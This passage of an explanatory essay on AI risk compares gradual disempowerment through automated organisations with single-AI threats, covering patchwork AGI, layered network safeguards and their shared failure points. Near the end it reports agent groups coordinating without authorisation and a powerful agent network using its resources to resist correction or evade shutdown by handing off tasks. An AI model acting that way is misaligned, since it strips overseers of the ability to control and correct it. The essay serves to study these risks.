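The tobacco industry is a real and much more harmful case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites its decades-long campaign to influence government policy and public attitudes. Few of its employees can have wanted smokers to die, but they had jobs to keep and sales targets to meet.

Leaders sometimes have little control over their organisations. In the discussion of Benthall's post, one person suggested that organisations at least serve their leaders, who don't want to wipe out humanity. Someone else replied that President Kennedy had trouble controlling parts of his own government during the Cuban missile crisis, when a mistake could have started a nuclear war.

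Members can still stop some harmful plans by refusing to take part or by telling outsiders. Suppose a plan needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If machines do most of the work and the plan needs only two people, the chance falls to 19%. Replacing the other 18 people with copies of one AI model might not restore the protection, because the copies would probably all make the same judgement.

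Benthall's critics discussed an early version of this problem when one participant asked whether Google was mostly made of people, given how much of its work happened in data centres. The reply was that Google's employees have agency and data centres don't have much. That was a fair answer at the time, but data centres now run agents that write code and carry out experiments. The automated firm that Patel described would have no human employees who could refuse an order.

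### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, even if no AI tries to seize power.

People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also just by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for work, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would mostly disappear, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want unless people got money some other way.

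Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and human officers might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated police force would not have that reason to refuse.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxes, so they can become less answerable to their citizens. But the comparison isn't exact, since they still need human officials and soldiers. Norway also stayed democratic after it found oil, although it kept taxing its citizens. A country with strong institutions might therefore keep them long after its government stopped needing most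 people's work.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that makes people check every decision may lose customers to a faster one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. Neither has to want people to lose influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. It concludes that much of managing the risk would have to come later, as society adopts AI, for example by making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

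People might not object at first, because they could be getting richer. They could live comfortably on government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues consider, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

One institution might correct another, as when a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it for their income, so power would shift from them to the government. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax.

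### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back. He says accounts like this one include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause major conflict before the AI exists.

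Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise. They thought resistance would be hard because companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and because AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. They and Jedlička therefore disagree mainly about how effective resistance would be. The local opposition that stopped some American data-centre projects supports Jedlička's view, but it worked while companies still needed permission from the people nearby, so it is weak evidence about a time when people have much less influence. Resistance also won't necessarily make the change safer, since a violent conflict over AI could itself be a disaster.

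Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could measure how many important decisions AI makes, require people to oversee some of them, and tax AI revenue to support human work. Developers could also build AI representatives that argue for individual people's interests. But the more a rule reduces profits, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't. The researchers therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

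### General ability spread across many agents

Organisations of AI agents also create a problem for safety testing. Most safety work assumes that a company will build one general AI, which it can examine before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that general ability may appear first in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence).

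Their example is a team of agents that divides up the work on a financial report none of them could produce alone. Experiments by Kim and his colleagues give this some support, since teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis. A patchwork AGI would have to do the same across nearly every kind of intellectual work, which is a far higher standard.

A network of this kind could do something dangerous even if tests of each agent alone found nothing wrong. Testing every combination is impractical, because even 100 agents can form nearly four million different teams of four, and developers keep adding new agents and tools. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and being sure that the whole system is safe.

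It might also be hard to tell when a patchwork AGI had arrived. Skills could accumulate slowly, or the network could improve suddenly when someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. Groups of agents can also do things their developers didn't plan. For example, METR reported in August 2026 that a large group had coordinated in ways nobody had authorised.

The claim that general ability will appear first in a network is much less certain. Tomašev and colleagues based it partly on the weaknesses of individual models, noting that most could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. A single model may therefore become general before any network of limited ones does. This progress affects the researchers' economic argument less, because businesses will still prefer a cheap specialised agent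 for work that doesn't need the best model. They also say their safeguards would be useful if several general AIs worked together.

They propose four layers of safeguards:

- rules for the markets in which agents trade services, such as linking every agent to a legal owner, rewarding safe behaviour and pausing activity when something unusual happens
- minimum safety standards for each agent, including a reliable way to stop it
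- monitoring of the whole network by independent people and software
- laws, insurance and international agreements that make owners responsible for harm

Several layers are useful only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four misses a tenth of dangerous events. If the failures are independent, all four will miss

0.1^4 = 0.0001

or one event in 10,000. But if one event in 100 involves false records that all four layers rely on, roughly one in 100 will get through.

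Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers would pay extra for a safety certificate. A rule that people must approve important actions could fail if agents made far more requests than people could read. Most of the proposals are undeveloped, so there's little evidence yet that they would work together.

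### Comparing the two paths

The organisational path looks safer if the organisation consists mainly of people. Bostrom expected this path to take decades or centuries, whereas the self-improving seed AI he described might need only weeks or hours. A slow change gives people time to notice harm, pass laws and try again when a law doesn't work. One participant in the discussion of Benthall's post added that harmful organisations already exist, so people can practise on them. If we can't make slow organisations with understandable goals serve people better, we probably can't make a fast and unfamiliar AI do so.

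Someone replied that an organisation may be harder to control than an AI, because employees lie, forget instructions and steal, while a computer's processor can rely on its memory. But a program can pursue a goal its makers didn't want even when all its parts work reliably. If it were also far more intelligent than its makers, they might not find out in time.

The advantage of slowness shrinks as organisations automate. The work left to people limits how fast an organisation can go, so managers who want more speed have a reason to remove people, including those who might have objected to a harmful plan. An organisation could keep its human checks and stay slower, but it would have to compete with faster organisations that had removed theirs.

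Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might still be easier to govern than a single AI. Regulators can record and slow the messages and payments that pass between agents, whereas it's hard to know what happens inside one large model. But the agents must communicate in a form that people or trusted software can understand. Patel's idea of AIs exchanging their internal representations directly would remove much of this advantage.

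Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many agents contribute to a harmful result. If one agent gathers misleading data, another draws a reasonable conclusion from it and a third acts on that conclusion, each owner can blame the others. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law already handles a similar problem by holding the firm liable as a whole. That works less well when the agents belong to different firms. A network is also harder to stop, since an agent may already have passed its task to others by the time somebody switches it off.

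The two paths also differ in how goals can go wrong. A single general AI is dangerous if its developers give it the wrong goals or fail to give it the ones they intended. In an organisation, every AI might do exactly what its user asked while the organisation as a whole moved away from what people want. Making each AI obedient would therefore solve much of the first problem but only part of the second. An organisation whose AIs were not obedient would have both problems.

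A single superintelligence would concentrate power in whoever controlled it, or in the AI itself if nobody did. Many competing organisations would spread power more widely, at least at first. But one could still become more powerful than the rest, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group of agents might use its resources to resist correction. They suggest taxes and limits to stop any group from gaining too much computing power. Enforcing those limits would require a central authority, which powerful people or the agents could try to take over.
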